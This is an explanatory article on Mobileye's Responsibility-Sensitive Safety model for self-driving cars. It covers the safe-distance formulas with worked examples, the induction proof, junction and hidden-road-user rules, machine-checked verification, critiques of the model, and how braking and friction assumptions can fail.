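# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the shift toward end-to-end autonomous driving

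## How self-driving software is organised, and what the dispute is about

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for self-driving cars that Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance chips and software, published in 2017. The rules define when the situation between two road users is dangerous and how each must then respond. They come with a proof that a car following them will not cause a collision, provided that stated assumptions hold, such as those about how hard other cars brake. Since 2017, much of the industry has moved from hand-written driving software towards neural networks that learn to drive from data, and companies disagree about how much hand-built structure a safe car still needs.

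Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They aimed for a car that never causes an accident, because no car can be guaranteed never to be in one. When a car is surrounded by traffic on a busy motorway, no manoeuvre rules out a crash that somebody else starts. They wanted to prove mathematically that a car met this standard, because demonstrating safety by counting miles driven is so slow. By their figures, human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that by driving alone would take around thirty billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

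### A cut-in, step by step

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway. A car 20 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 25 metres per second, starts to drift into the self-driving car's lane. The gap shrinks by 5 metres every second, so the cars will collide in four seconds if neither changes speed.

The older way to build the software is the modular stack, in which engineers develop perception, prediction, planning and control as separate parts. Perception turns camera images, and on many cars radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, into a sensing state, an explicit description of what is around the car. For example, it might contain the positions of the lane lines and one car 20 metres ahead, travelling at 25 metres per second and moving sideways at perhaps 1 metre per second.

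Prediction turns that description into forecasts. At 1 metre per second, the other car needs three or four seconds to change lanes, but its driver may also change her mind, so a predictor often outputs several possible futures. These depend partly on what the self-driving car does. The other driver may abandon the lane change if it speeds up, and will probably move in if it slows down. Mobileye makes this point when it separates perception, which concerns the present state of the road, from driving policy, its term for choosing what to do next.

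The planner makes that choice. One textbook method draws a grid with distance along the road on one axis and time on the other. It blocks every cell in which the car would come too close to another road user's forecast position, then searches the remaining cells for the best-scoring route. The merging car blocks a band of cells from the moment it crosses the line. The planner can choose a route below the band, by slowing and falling in behind, or above it, by getting past first. If the best-scoring route is to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the two cars' speeds match after two and a half seconds, with just under 14 metres left between them. Control, the last stage, converts the chosen trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle.

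Not much information passes between these parts. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists it for a research driving model called UniAD. The planner receives tracked road users with forecasts six seconds ahead, a map of the drivable area, the car's own motion and a navigation command such as "left". It outputs six waypoints, half a second apart. In the cut-in, the spacing between waypoints would shrink from about 15 metres to about 12.5 as the car slows. Because the interface is fixed, Look could replace UniAD's learned planner with each of sixteen hand-written ones in turn without changing the perception.

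Narrow interfaces make it easier to trace a fault to one part, but they also discard information. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a label. Information about a flashing indicator, or a driver glancing over her shoulder, may never reach the planner. Errors can also pass from one stage to the next. If perception puts the merging car in the wrong lane, every later stage relies on that error, even if it works correctly itself. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers often tune perception to score well on detection tests that are only weakly related to good planning.

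In end-to-end driving, engineers train one system as a whole, from sensor input to a trajectory or a control command. Training adjusts the network until its trajectories resemble those of good drivers or score well in simulation. If training goes well, the network slows the car when the images resemble the start of a cut-in, although nobody wrote a rule that a car crossing the lane line becomes the car to follow. "None of this is hand-programmed," Alex Kendall, head of the British company Wayve, told Fortune (2025). The idea dates back to at least 1989, when a system called ALVINN steered a vehicle with a network of 29 hidden units that took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser laser scan.

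Modern systems rarely have ALVINN's internal structure, which is why Guan and colleagues call "end-to-end" an overloaded term. Many end-to-end systems still produce readable object lists or maps before they output a trajectory. UniAD does, which allowed Look to connect hand-written planners to it. Joint training makes such a system end-to-end, whether or not it has intermediate outputs that a person or another program can read.

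### World model, planner, specification, evidence

In the walk-through above, the 14-metre gap behind a car travelling at 25 metres per second resulted from the weights that engineers gave to comfort, progress and closeness to other cars. Nobody decided whether that gap was enough. Deciding that requires a safety specification, which arguments about self-driving often confuse with three other things.

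A world model predicts how the surroundings will change. It may consist of hand-written equations or a trained network. In the cut-in, it might predict that the other car will be fully in the lane within four seconds, or that it cannot brake harder than a certain rate. The planner chooses the trajectory. The safety specification defines which behaviour counts as safe, for instance that the car must always keep enough room to stop if the car in front brakes hard. It doesn't choose a trajectory, and many trajectories satisfy it, including staying parked. The evidence is what supports the claim that a particular car meets the specification, such as a proof, a set of simulations or a record of miles driven.

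*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper about AI systems in general, makes nearly the same distinctions. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which supplies a proof or a numerical bound. The verifier's result holds only relative to the world model. RSS fits this scheme well. Its limit on how hard the front car brakes is part of a very simple world model, its safe distances and required responses are the specification, and its proof is the evidence.

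That list does not include a particular planner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe RSS as "agnostic to the manner in which it is implemented", and Dalrymple and colleagues likewise leave open how developers produce the AI system that the verifier checks. Engineers can therefore write the specification by hand and still train the planner, a combination that Mobileye describes. Mobileye's *Driving Policy*, an undated page, explains that the company trains its planner by reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad. Slides that Jack Weast of Mobileye prepared for the US standards agency NIST show an "AI-based planner" that proposes an action and a separate checker that tests it against the RSS rules. The checker needs estimates of distances and speeds, so if a network outputs only a trajectory, another component must supply them.

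The reverse combination, a hand-written planner with no formal specification, is also possible. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues surveyed how companies argued that their cars' decisions were safe. The companies cited miles driven, how often a safety driver had to step in, simulation, lists of test scenarios, and proprietary methods. None of this evidence requires a general statement of what the car should do when another driver cuts in.

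Crash records are the same kind of evidence. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports on more than 220 million driverless miles in *From the road* (2026). Its cars were in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, whereas the RSS proof concerns only crashes that the car causes, so a car could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

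### Driver assistance, driverless cars and two kinds of safety

The standard of evidence required depends on whether a person is watching the road. The industry uses a scale of six levels, from 0 to 5, published by the engineering society SAE International. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) puts the main dividing line between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the human is driving, even with both feet off the pedals. The driver has to supervise all the time and be ready to take over, possibly without warning. A Level 1 feature either keeps the car in its lane or keeps its distance from the car ahead, and a Level 2 feature can do both at once.

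From Level 3 upwards, the human is not driving while the feature is on. A Level 3 system, such as one for traffic jams, may still require the person in the driver's seat to take over, but Levels 4 and 5 never do. SAE International's example of Level 4 is a local driverless taxi. It works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers built it for. A Level 5 car would drive everywhere.

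If a Level 2 car fails to slow for the cut-in, the driver can still brake. A driverless taxi has no one to do that, so its software needs a very long mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of driving hours between failures of a given kind. Software that is good enough to sell as driver assistance may therefore be far from good enough to run without a driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls gradually improving a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit", partly because human supervisors handle situations that the software would have got wrong. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, since some of its rivals are taking this route, but driverless cars do need a much lower failure rate.

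"Safe" also has two meanings here. Functional safety concerns whether hardware and software work as designed, without failed chips or bugs. The car industry's standard for it, ISO 26262, sets failure targets for hardware and prescribes how companies should specify, write and test software. But a car can crash even when every component works as designed. During the cut-in, for example, the planner might hold its speed to squeeze past because its designers put too much weight on progress. RSS addresses only what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call nominal safety, which is whether the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software run free of error.

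*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, stated that no standard for nominal safety existed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), has since filled part of the gap. It deals with hazards caused by inadequate specifications or component performance, while ISO 26262 covers faults. ISO 21448 provides a framework for arguing that the remaining risk is reasonable, but it does not include the kind of formula RSS provides, such as one for how much room a car should leave behind a merging vehicle.

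The 2017 paper also treats perception errors separately from planning errors, because they need different tests. Perception can largely be tested on recorded images with known answers, since the software either detects the merging car or misses it. Recordings are much less useful for testing a planner, because the other driver doesn't react to what the planner does.

### The dispute

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power, above all search and learning, eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. He argued that built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds back progress.

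Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Others have applied his argument to driving, including the blogger krim, who in *The Bitter Lesson about Self-Driving Cars* tells engineers to stop teaching machines to drive the way humans think they drive. Driving invites the comparison because engineers spent years writing rules for it and still kept meeting odd situations. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) attributes the revival of end-to-end learning to scale, with fleets of cars now supplying millions of hours of driving to train on. Driving is also a harder test than a board game, because a car that mishandles one cut-in in a thousand is not safe enough to use, whereas a chess program that blunders once in a thousand games may still be the best player in the world.

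The companies disagree about end-to-end driving. Tesla, Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are building single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar. Mobileye sides with Waymo. In *Compound AI* (2025), it argues for a compound AI system, which combines specialised components, both learned and hand-written, and holds that the principles in RSS "don't need to be learned".

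The camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Waymo has given up what it calls "modular spaghetti" and "brittle human priors" in favour of fewer, larger models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that passes training signals through the whole network but still outputs readable objects and road elements. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* takes its title from that description. Much of the dispute is therefore about what should surround the trained network, and each company recommends roughly what it has already built. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo's head start, and Mobileye, which devised RSS, is no more neutral than Waymo.

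The dispute involves questions that need different kinds of answer. Some are about RSS: what it requires of a car, how its proof works, what happens on the road when one of its assumptions fails, how much its caution slows traffic, and who should set its parameters. Others are about the driving software: why companies turned to end-to-end driving, which parts of the old stack they actually replaced, and whether Mobileye's case against a single network is sound. It is also disputed whether learned planners drive better than hand-written ones given the same perception, and how much a good crash record can establish without a proof. The remaining questions are whether a formal rule can constrain a learned driver, and whether the success of learned driving is a reason to doubt formal safety models in other open physical settings.

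## The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules and their proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues settled for a car that never causes a collision, because a car surrounded by motorway traffic can't rule out being hit. Such situations will arise on any motorway with more than two lanes, so a car programmed to avoid them would have to stay parked.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew on tort law to define what it means to "cause" a collision. Under tort law, people owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their actions could hurt. The law doesn't state in advance how many metres of room that requires. Courts decide case by case, and their answers change with social norms. Drivers allow for other people's mistakes but not for everything that is physically possible, because nobody could drive that way. RSS sets numerical values for those allowances. For instance, it assumes that the car in front may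 brake suddenly, but no harder than a stated rate.

Many sets of numbers would count as careful, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added further conditions. The rules should agree with human judgement about who was careless, and they should let a car make progress. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would be very careful, but in dense traffic it would wait for ever and block the road. Engineers must also be able to verify that a car follows the rules. This is hard because a harmless-looking action could lead, many steps later, to a crash that is the car's fault. RSS therefore uses conditions that a car can check at the present moment, with a proof by induction to cover the future.

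The mathematics formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

### The safe distance, term by term

Two cars are travelling in the same direction in a single lane, and neither ever reverses. The rear car needs enough room to stop if the front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking RSS assumes it might use. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate, a_acc, throughout its response time ρ. It then brakes at b_min, the gentlest braking RSS allows it in this situation. RSS takes b_min to be smaller than b_max.

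Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars. During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ at its original speed, plus another ½ a_acc ρ² because it is accelerating. By then its speed is v_r + ρ a_acc. A car braking at rate b from speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the rear car needs another (v_r + ρ a_acc)²/(2 b_min). The front car also moves forward while it stops, by v_f²/(2 b_max), and the rear car can use that room too. The safe distance is therefore:

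d = [ v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max) ]₊

The plus sign outside the brackets replaces a negative result with zero. The result is negative when the front car is much faster than the rear one.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but this is enough to rule out an earlier collision because the front car loses speed faster than the rear car does. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster until it stops. The gap may grow at first, but once it starts shrinking it can't grow again, so it is smallest at either the start or the end. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, works through the four possible patterns of speeds and shows that the argument holds only if b_min is below b_max. If the rear car braked harder than the front one, the cars could collide before stopping even though their calculated stopping points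 were in the right order.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a_acc = 3.5 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 30 metres during the response time, plus 1.75 metres from accelerating. It is then travelling at 33.5 m/s and needs 140.3 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres. The safe distance is 30 + 1.75 + 140.3 − 56.3, or about 116 metres, which is 3.9 seconds of headway. Mobileye compares the formula with the two-second rule that human drivers use, which would give 60 metres at this speed.

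About 84 of the 116 metres is the difference between the two cars' braking distances, so the result depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the safe distance would rise to 172 metres.

### Dangerous situations and the proof by induction

On a single lane, a situation is dangerous whenever the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The danger threshold is the moment the situation became dangerous. From then on, the rear car must make a proper response. During the response time ρ, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a_acc. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

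None of this requires an emergency stop. With the values above, the rear car has to brake at only half the rate assumed for the car in front.

The proof that a car obeying these rules never hits the car in front goes in steps, each starting from a safe gap. The first step does so because the rules let a parked car set off only when the gap is safe. If the gap then stays safe for ever, there is no collision, because two cars can't touch without first being too close. If the gap becomes unsafe, at that moment it equals the safe distance, which is by definition enough for the rear car to respond, brake and stop without a collision, even if the front car brakes at b_max. So if the rear car makes the proper response, either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops and waits until it is. Either way, the car returns to a safe gap without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next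 step.

RSS doesn't have to predict traffic minutes ahead, because its proof considers only one episode of braking and makes no guess about what the other driver intends. The guarantee is one-sided. The rear car won't hit the front car even if the front driver is careless, as long as that driver doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse.

When there are several other cars, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have the self-driving car work out its proper response to each one separately, which they call a star-shaped calculation, and then follow the strictest. This works because each response to a car ahead sets an upper limit on acceleration. If one car ahead requires braking of at least 4 m/s² and another only requires the self-driving car not to speed up, braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. The duty towards the car behind sets a lower limit on acceleration, but it only forbids braking harder than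 8 m/s², so the car can meet its duties in both directions.

A small change to the rules could break this proof. Suppose the front car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind. A car with a braking car ahead and a fast-approaching car behind would then have to slow down and speed up at once. To resolve the conflict, its software would have to consider all the nearby cars together, which takes far more computing. The induction would also no longer work pair by pair.

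### Moving sideways and meeting oncoming cars

To handle several lanes, RSS describes each car's position by how far along the lane it is and how far across. A bend then counts as a straight road, and a car that follows the edge of a widening lane counts as not moving sideways.

The safe lateral distance follows the same reasoning as the safe distance along the road. RSS assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways until neither is moving across the road. They must still be at least a small margin, μ, apart, to allow for the slight weaving of any real car. With illustrative values of one second for the response time, 0.2 m/s² for sideways acceleration, 0.8 m/s² for sideways braking and 10 centimetres for the margin, two cars keeping straight in neighbouring lanes need only 35 centimetres between them. If one of them is drifting towards the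 other at 1 m/s, they need 2.2 metres.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both along the road and across it, because they can't collide otherwise. Cars side by side are too close only along the road, while cars following each other in one lane are usually too close only across it. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses this two-part test.

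The danger threshold is the moment when the second of the two distances becomes unsafe. The response depends on which distance that was. If it was the gap along the road, the rear car brakes. If it was the sideways gap, any car moving sideways must stop that movement.

In the cut-in from the previous section, a car 20 metres ahead, travelling at 25 m/s, drifts at 1 m/s into the lane of a self-driving car travelling at 30 m/s. With the braking values used above, the safe distance is 133 metres, so the cars were already too close along the road before the drift began. That was harmless while they stayed in separate lanes. The sideways gap becomes unsafe almost as soon as the drift starts, because cars in neighbouring lanes are usually less than the required 2.2 metres apart. The other car must therefore stop drifting, while the self-driving car only has to keep going straight.

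Oncoming traffic needs a separate formula, since neither car is behind the other and both have to brake. RSS requires less braking from the car in the correct lane. If a car overtaking on a country road meets an oncoming car, both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the overtaking car must brake at 4 m/s² but the oncoming car at only 3 m/s², they need about 205 metres between them, assuming the same response time and acceleration as before. The formula adds together the distances both cars travel during their response times and while braking to a stop. Nothing is subtracted, because neither car is moving away from the other.

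If every car makes the proper response on a road whose lanes all run in parallel, no two cars collide. The proof repeats the earlier induction. This guarantee is weaker than the single-lane one. It requires both cars to follow the rules, because a car that keeps straight can't stop its neighbour from steering into it.

### When the other driver does not respond

The fifth rule covers part of that gap. If another car fails to make its proper response, the self-driving car must assume that the other car will carry on as it is now, and look for a way to brake or steer that avoids the collision and ends in a situation that is no longer dangerous. This evasive manoeuvre must respect the car's duties towards everyone else. For instance, it can't involve braking harder than b_max, because a following car relies on that limit. If no such manoeuvre exists, the self-driving car has no further duty.

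In the cut-in, RSS would require the self-driving car to brake once the other driver continued into its lane. The planner described in the previous section did brake, but settled 14 metres behind the merging car. With the values used here, RSS requires a gap of 89 metres at 25 m/s, so the car would have to keep falling back.

Evasive action may break ordinary traffic rules. If an object suddenly appears in front of the car, Mobileye says the car must veer into the next lane, even across lane lines, as long as this doesn't cause another collision.

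### Junctions

Lane geometry alone gives unreasonable results at a T-junction. A car approaching a stop sign on the side road is moving sideways at high speed relative to the main road, so a car on the main road would have to slow down for every vehicle that approached the sign. RSS therefore takes priority into account, and treats the gap as safe if the car on the side road can still stop before it enters the main road.

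If that car can no longer stop in time, the gap is still safe under RSS if the side-road car is closer to the point where their routes cross and the main-road car could stop behind it. The main-road car must then brake if the situation later becomes dangerous. In practice, "given, not taken" means that having priority doesn't entitle a driver to hit someone he could have stopped for. Similarly, a car with a green light has priority, but it must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop.

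A further test covers cars that creep slowly into a junction. The gap is safe if there is no point that both cars could reach at the same time. If danger then arises, both cars must brake. If the self-driving car can't tell which way another car will go, it must satisfy the rules for every possible route. In a car park with no routes, RSS compares the sets of paths that each car could take while braking or driving on.

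RSS treats pedestrians the same way, but with different numbers. On a residential street, a standing pedestrian might set off in any direction, so RSS accounts for all of them. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², she could move 50 centimetres before she stopped, so cars must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around her. On a fast road with a pavement beside it, cars have priority and may assume that she will stay on the pavement.

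### Hidden road users

If a car had to allow for a vehicle moving at any speed in every hidden spot, it could never pull out from behind a building onto a main road. Mobileye estimates that planning for a child running out from behind any parked car, without further assumptions, would hold a car below 1 m/s, even when it was 5 metres from the parked cars.

RSS instead lets a car rule out two kinds of hidden situation as unreasonable. In the first, a hidden road user is moving faster than a limit that depends on the place and on who has priority. The second could not have arisen if the hidden road users had followed RSS themselves.

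The second assumption makes ordinary motorway driving possible. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop. If it had to allow for a stationary car hidden just in front of the car ahead, it would have to stay at least 45 metres back, and much motorway traffic travels closer than that. RSS allows a shorter gap by assuming that the car ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that assumption is wrong, the car ahead may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary car that the follower can't avoid.

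Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still prove that if every road user follows the full rules, including those for hidden traffic, nobody collides, a result they call "utopia". The additional step is to show, by induction on the distance between them, that road users who can't see each other will act as if they could. Two road users 10 centimetres apart must be able to see each other. If two that are further apart can't, a third must be blocking the view, and the third is responding properly to both. That rules out the unreasonable situations, so both hidden road users must already be allowing for one another. The printed proof of this step considers only views blocked by another road user, although the paper's examples include buildings and fences. The rule about unreasonable speeds is meant to cover those cases, but the proof doesn't work through them.

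### Working out who is responsible

Under RSS, crash investigators trace the vehicles' positions and speeds back to the danger threshold and see whether the gap along the road or the gap across it became unsafe last. The order determines what each driver should have done from then on. Any driver who did not do it is responsible, and there may be more than one.

When nothing blocks anyone's view, at least one of the two drivers in a collision must have broken a rule, but when traffic is hidden, neither may have. In the motorway example, the follower was entitled to its assumption and the stationary car did nothing wrong. The driver who swerved was too close to the stationary car, but he wasn't in the crash.

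*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a driver departs from the proper response and other road users benefit. RSS measures compliance with a standard, which does not always reflect the good or harm a driver's action did. Courts that apply a duty of care face a similar problem.

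Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* tests whether the procedure's verdicts match common sense. It uses 37 situations that lead to crashes, which the US road safety agency NHTSA identified from a 2004 crash database. Together they account for about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. The main verdicts are as follows.

| Situation | Condition | Responsible under RSS |
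|---|---|---|
| A car hits a slower, braking or stopped car ahead | The gap behind the front car became unsafe | The rear car |
| A car changes lanes in front of another | It left less than the safe distance | The car changing lanes |
| A car drifts out of its lane | The sideways gap was safe beforehand | The drifting car |
| An overtaking car meets oncoming traffic | It moved across when the cars were already too close | The overtaking car |
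| An overtaking car meets oncoming traffic | It moved across when both still had room to stop | Both, for failing to brake |
| A car turns across an oncoming car with priority | The oncoming car had room to stop | The oncoming car |
| A car turns across an oncoming car with priority | The oncoming car did not have room to stop | The turning car |
| A pedestrian steps out from a hidden position | The car's speed was reasonable, it did not accelerate, it braked, and it was slower on average than the pedestrian | The pedestrian |

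Most of these verdicts are what a human driver would expect. The first verdict on turning across traffic is less expected, because it puts all the responsibility on a driver who had right of way. Mobileye concedes that people would often assign some blame to the driver who violated the right of way, but answers that RSS never clears the self-driving car of blame that people would assign it. That is true if the self-driving car has priority, because RSS then holds it to a stricter standard than people would. But if the self-driving car is the one turning, RSS clears it of a crash for which, by Mobileye's own account, people would often partly blame it.

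The study is also more limited than the 99.4% figure implies. It leaves out vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects, because RSS concerns encounters between road users. It uses diagrams of typical situations rather than reconstructions of actual crashes. Mobileye both applied RSS to these situations and judged whether the results matched common sense.

### Machine-checked proofs of the longitudinal rules

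The 2017 proofs were written for human readers, who can miss mistakes. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They wrote the rules as a small program that runs in a loop. If the gap is safe, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits. Otherwise, they must make the proper response. The cars then move according to the equations of motion.

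They proved that the rear car never runs into the front car, whatever choices the program makes and however many times it repeats. The proof relies on showing that, at every step, the rear car's stopping point never lies beyond the front car's. They proved the same result for cars driving towards each other, but assumed the same minimum braking rate for both cars, whereas the 2017 paper lets the car in the correct lane brake more gently.

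They also proved that the safe distance is the smallest that works. If the gap is any shorter, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. In the example above, a gap of 115 metres instead of 116 would allow a crash under the same assumptions.

A proof about a model is of limited use if the software in the car does something else. The model leaves many choices open, but a real controller has to pick one each time. Strauss and Mitsch showed how to prove that a given controller only makes choices the model allows. The safety proof then applies to that controller too. They also proved that their translation of such controllers into Python preserves this property. For software without such a proof, they generated monitors that compare a car's behaviour with the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step after it should have started to respond. The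 monitor raised an alarm at that point, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash that followed.

The lateral rules remain unproved in this system. The longitudinal proofs don't easily extend to them because a car can switch from moving left to moving right without a pause, whereas it has to stop before it reverses. The translation to Python treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact, and the model of motion ignores tyre friction.

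### A logical framework, with goals

Hasuo defines an RSS rule as a condition that a car can check from current measurements, paired with a proper response. If the condition holds, carrying out the response from that moment must not lead to a collision, assuming that others behave responsibly. The response must also be responsible behaviour itself, so that others can make the same assumption. Hasuo then proves that a car has no collisions if, at every moment, it either satisfies the condition of some rule or is carrying out a response that it began while its condition held.

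The theorem is simple, but as Hasuo points out, satisfying it is hard. Every situation on the road needs a rule, and each rule needs its own proof. Proving that complicated driving software complies is also hard, especially if it contains neural networks. Hasuo's second test is less rigorous than his first. Because the five common-sense rules are informal, he can argue that a response is responsible but can't strictly prove it. The basic framework doesn't cover errors in perception.

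*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu, Hasuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how RSS makes proofs manageable. RSS splits safety into a theorem that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules and an assumption that everyone does follow them. The cars' software affects only the assumption, so the theorem can ignore how the software works.

The original rules also don't ensure that a car reaches its goal. A car that must pull over because it is leaving its operational design domain could obey every rule and never reach the hard shoulder. Hasuo's group addressed this in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022). They designed a logic, called dFHL, for statements that combine a starting condition, a manoeuvre, a goal and a safety condition. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains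 that such a statement means that if the starting condition is true, the manoeuvre will finish, reach the goal and keep the safety condition true throughout.

Pulling over takes several manoeuvres. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes a version in which the car changes first to lane 2 and then to lane 3. The logic starts with the last manoeuvre and derives what must be true for it to succeed. That condition becomes part of the goal of the manoeuvre before it. Repeating this step back to the first manoeuvre gives a condition that the car can check before it begins. In the group's experiments, the extended rules were effective at both avoiding collisions and reaching the goal.

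Haydon and colleagues applied the approach to a junction where a car turns right across the path of an oncoming one, as in countries that drive on the left. Given a model of each car and a chosen response, their algorithm found the safety condition. In tests, the condition was safe and not overly cautious. The proof covers only that junction layout and that response, and other layouts need their own proofs. Software that uses RSS doesn't always have a suitable rule for the road it is on. Haydon and colleagues cite a report that an automated driver in the CARLA simulator behaved dangerously at a junction even though an open RSS library was checking it. The library was essentially applying the rule for following another car in a single lane.

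### Obligations and other people's crashes

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, formalised the common-sense rules themselves using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Unlike standard logics of necessity, in which anything necessary is also true, deontic logic allows for drivers who fail to do what they ought to. Their version covers the first three rules and a permission to change lanes without waiting for a perfect gap, but leaves out all distances and speeds. They omitted the rules on limited visibility and evasive action as too vague, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define both mathematically.

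Under the first version of the right-of-way rule, a car should not proceed unless everyone else had yielded to it. But a car sliding on a wet road can't help proceeding, so this version would oblige it to make everyone else yield, which it can't do. Under the revised rule, a car does not proceed if nobody has granted it the right of way. The whole group also has an obligation to let someone go, because otherwise every car could wait forever.

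Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mainly criticize the star-shaped calculation, in which a self-driving car considers only crashes between itself and each other car. Suppose the car brakes repeatedly for no good reason, the car behind it brakes too, and a third car hits the second. In the logic they use, a car that could refrain from bringing about such a crash but doesn't has brought it about. They conclude that RSS permits a car to help cause accidents between others.

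This doesn't contradict the collision proof, because if all three drivers had followed RSS, the third would have kept a safe distance and nobody would have crashed. But the pairwise rules that let RSS run with little computation also give the self-driving car no responsibility toward the third driver, even when the car's designers could foresee that braking this way would cause crashes on a road where many people follow too closely.

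## What the proof assumes, and what happens when an assumption fails

The proof that a car following RSS never hits the car in front holds only under these conditions:

1. The car in front brakes no harder than b_max.
2. The following car can brake at b_min or harder once its response time is over.
3. The following car measures positions and speeds correctly.
4. It knows which lane each car is in and who has right of way.
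5. Other road users keep within the limits RSS assumes, for instance by not reversing into the car behind.

If a condition fails, responsibility under RSS depends on whose behaviour the condition concerned. A front driver who brakes harder than b_max has broken the rules and is responsible for the crash. But if the following car can't reach b_min because of ice, or its sensors miss the car ahead, it doesn't make its proper response and is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that failed hardware, software bugs and sensing mistakes can cause crashes of this kind. They aim for no more than one per billion hours of driving, or about 3.3 million years of driving for an average American.

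### Brakes, tyres and ice

In the earlier motorway example, both cars were travelling at 30 m/s and the safe distance was 116 metres. That distance assumed the front car would brake at no more than 8 m/s² and the rear car at no less than 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 metres instead of 56. A rear car that accelerates during its response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², as the rules allow, hits it at about 34 km/h.

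The proof no longer rules out a crash, but a crash isn't certain, because the formula combines several worst cases. If the rear car also braked at 8 m/s², it would stop 14 metres short of the front car even if the front car stopped instantly. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, the rear car can't know how good the front car's brakes are. Raising b_max covers more cases but makes the rear car keep a longer following distance.

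Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined these conditions in a project to validate and improve RSS. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye and supported the research, so the criticism comes partly from people who wanted RSS to work. The researchers note that most cars can't brake much harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some can. Owners fit better brakes and grippier tyres, and even low tyre pressure can improve braking. A car may also stop faster than any brakes allow if it hits a fallen boulder. Manufacturers could cap how hard cars brake, but those cars would then hit more of the things that drivers brake to avoid.

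The following car's braking is also uncertain. Braking force can't exceed the force pressing the tyres onto the road multiplied by the coefficient of friction. On a downhill slope, the tyres press less firmly and gravity pulls the car forwards. If the coefficient is 0.1, as it might be on ice, a car on a one-in-ten slope can't slow down at all. Turning also uses grip. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and the car needs 6 m/s² of that to turn, only about 5.3 m/s² remains for braking. Brakes also weaken when they overheat, get wet or wear out. If the rear car in the motorway example braked at 3 m/s² instead of 4, it could hit the front car at about 60 km/h.

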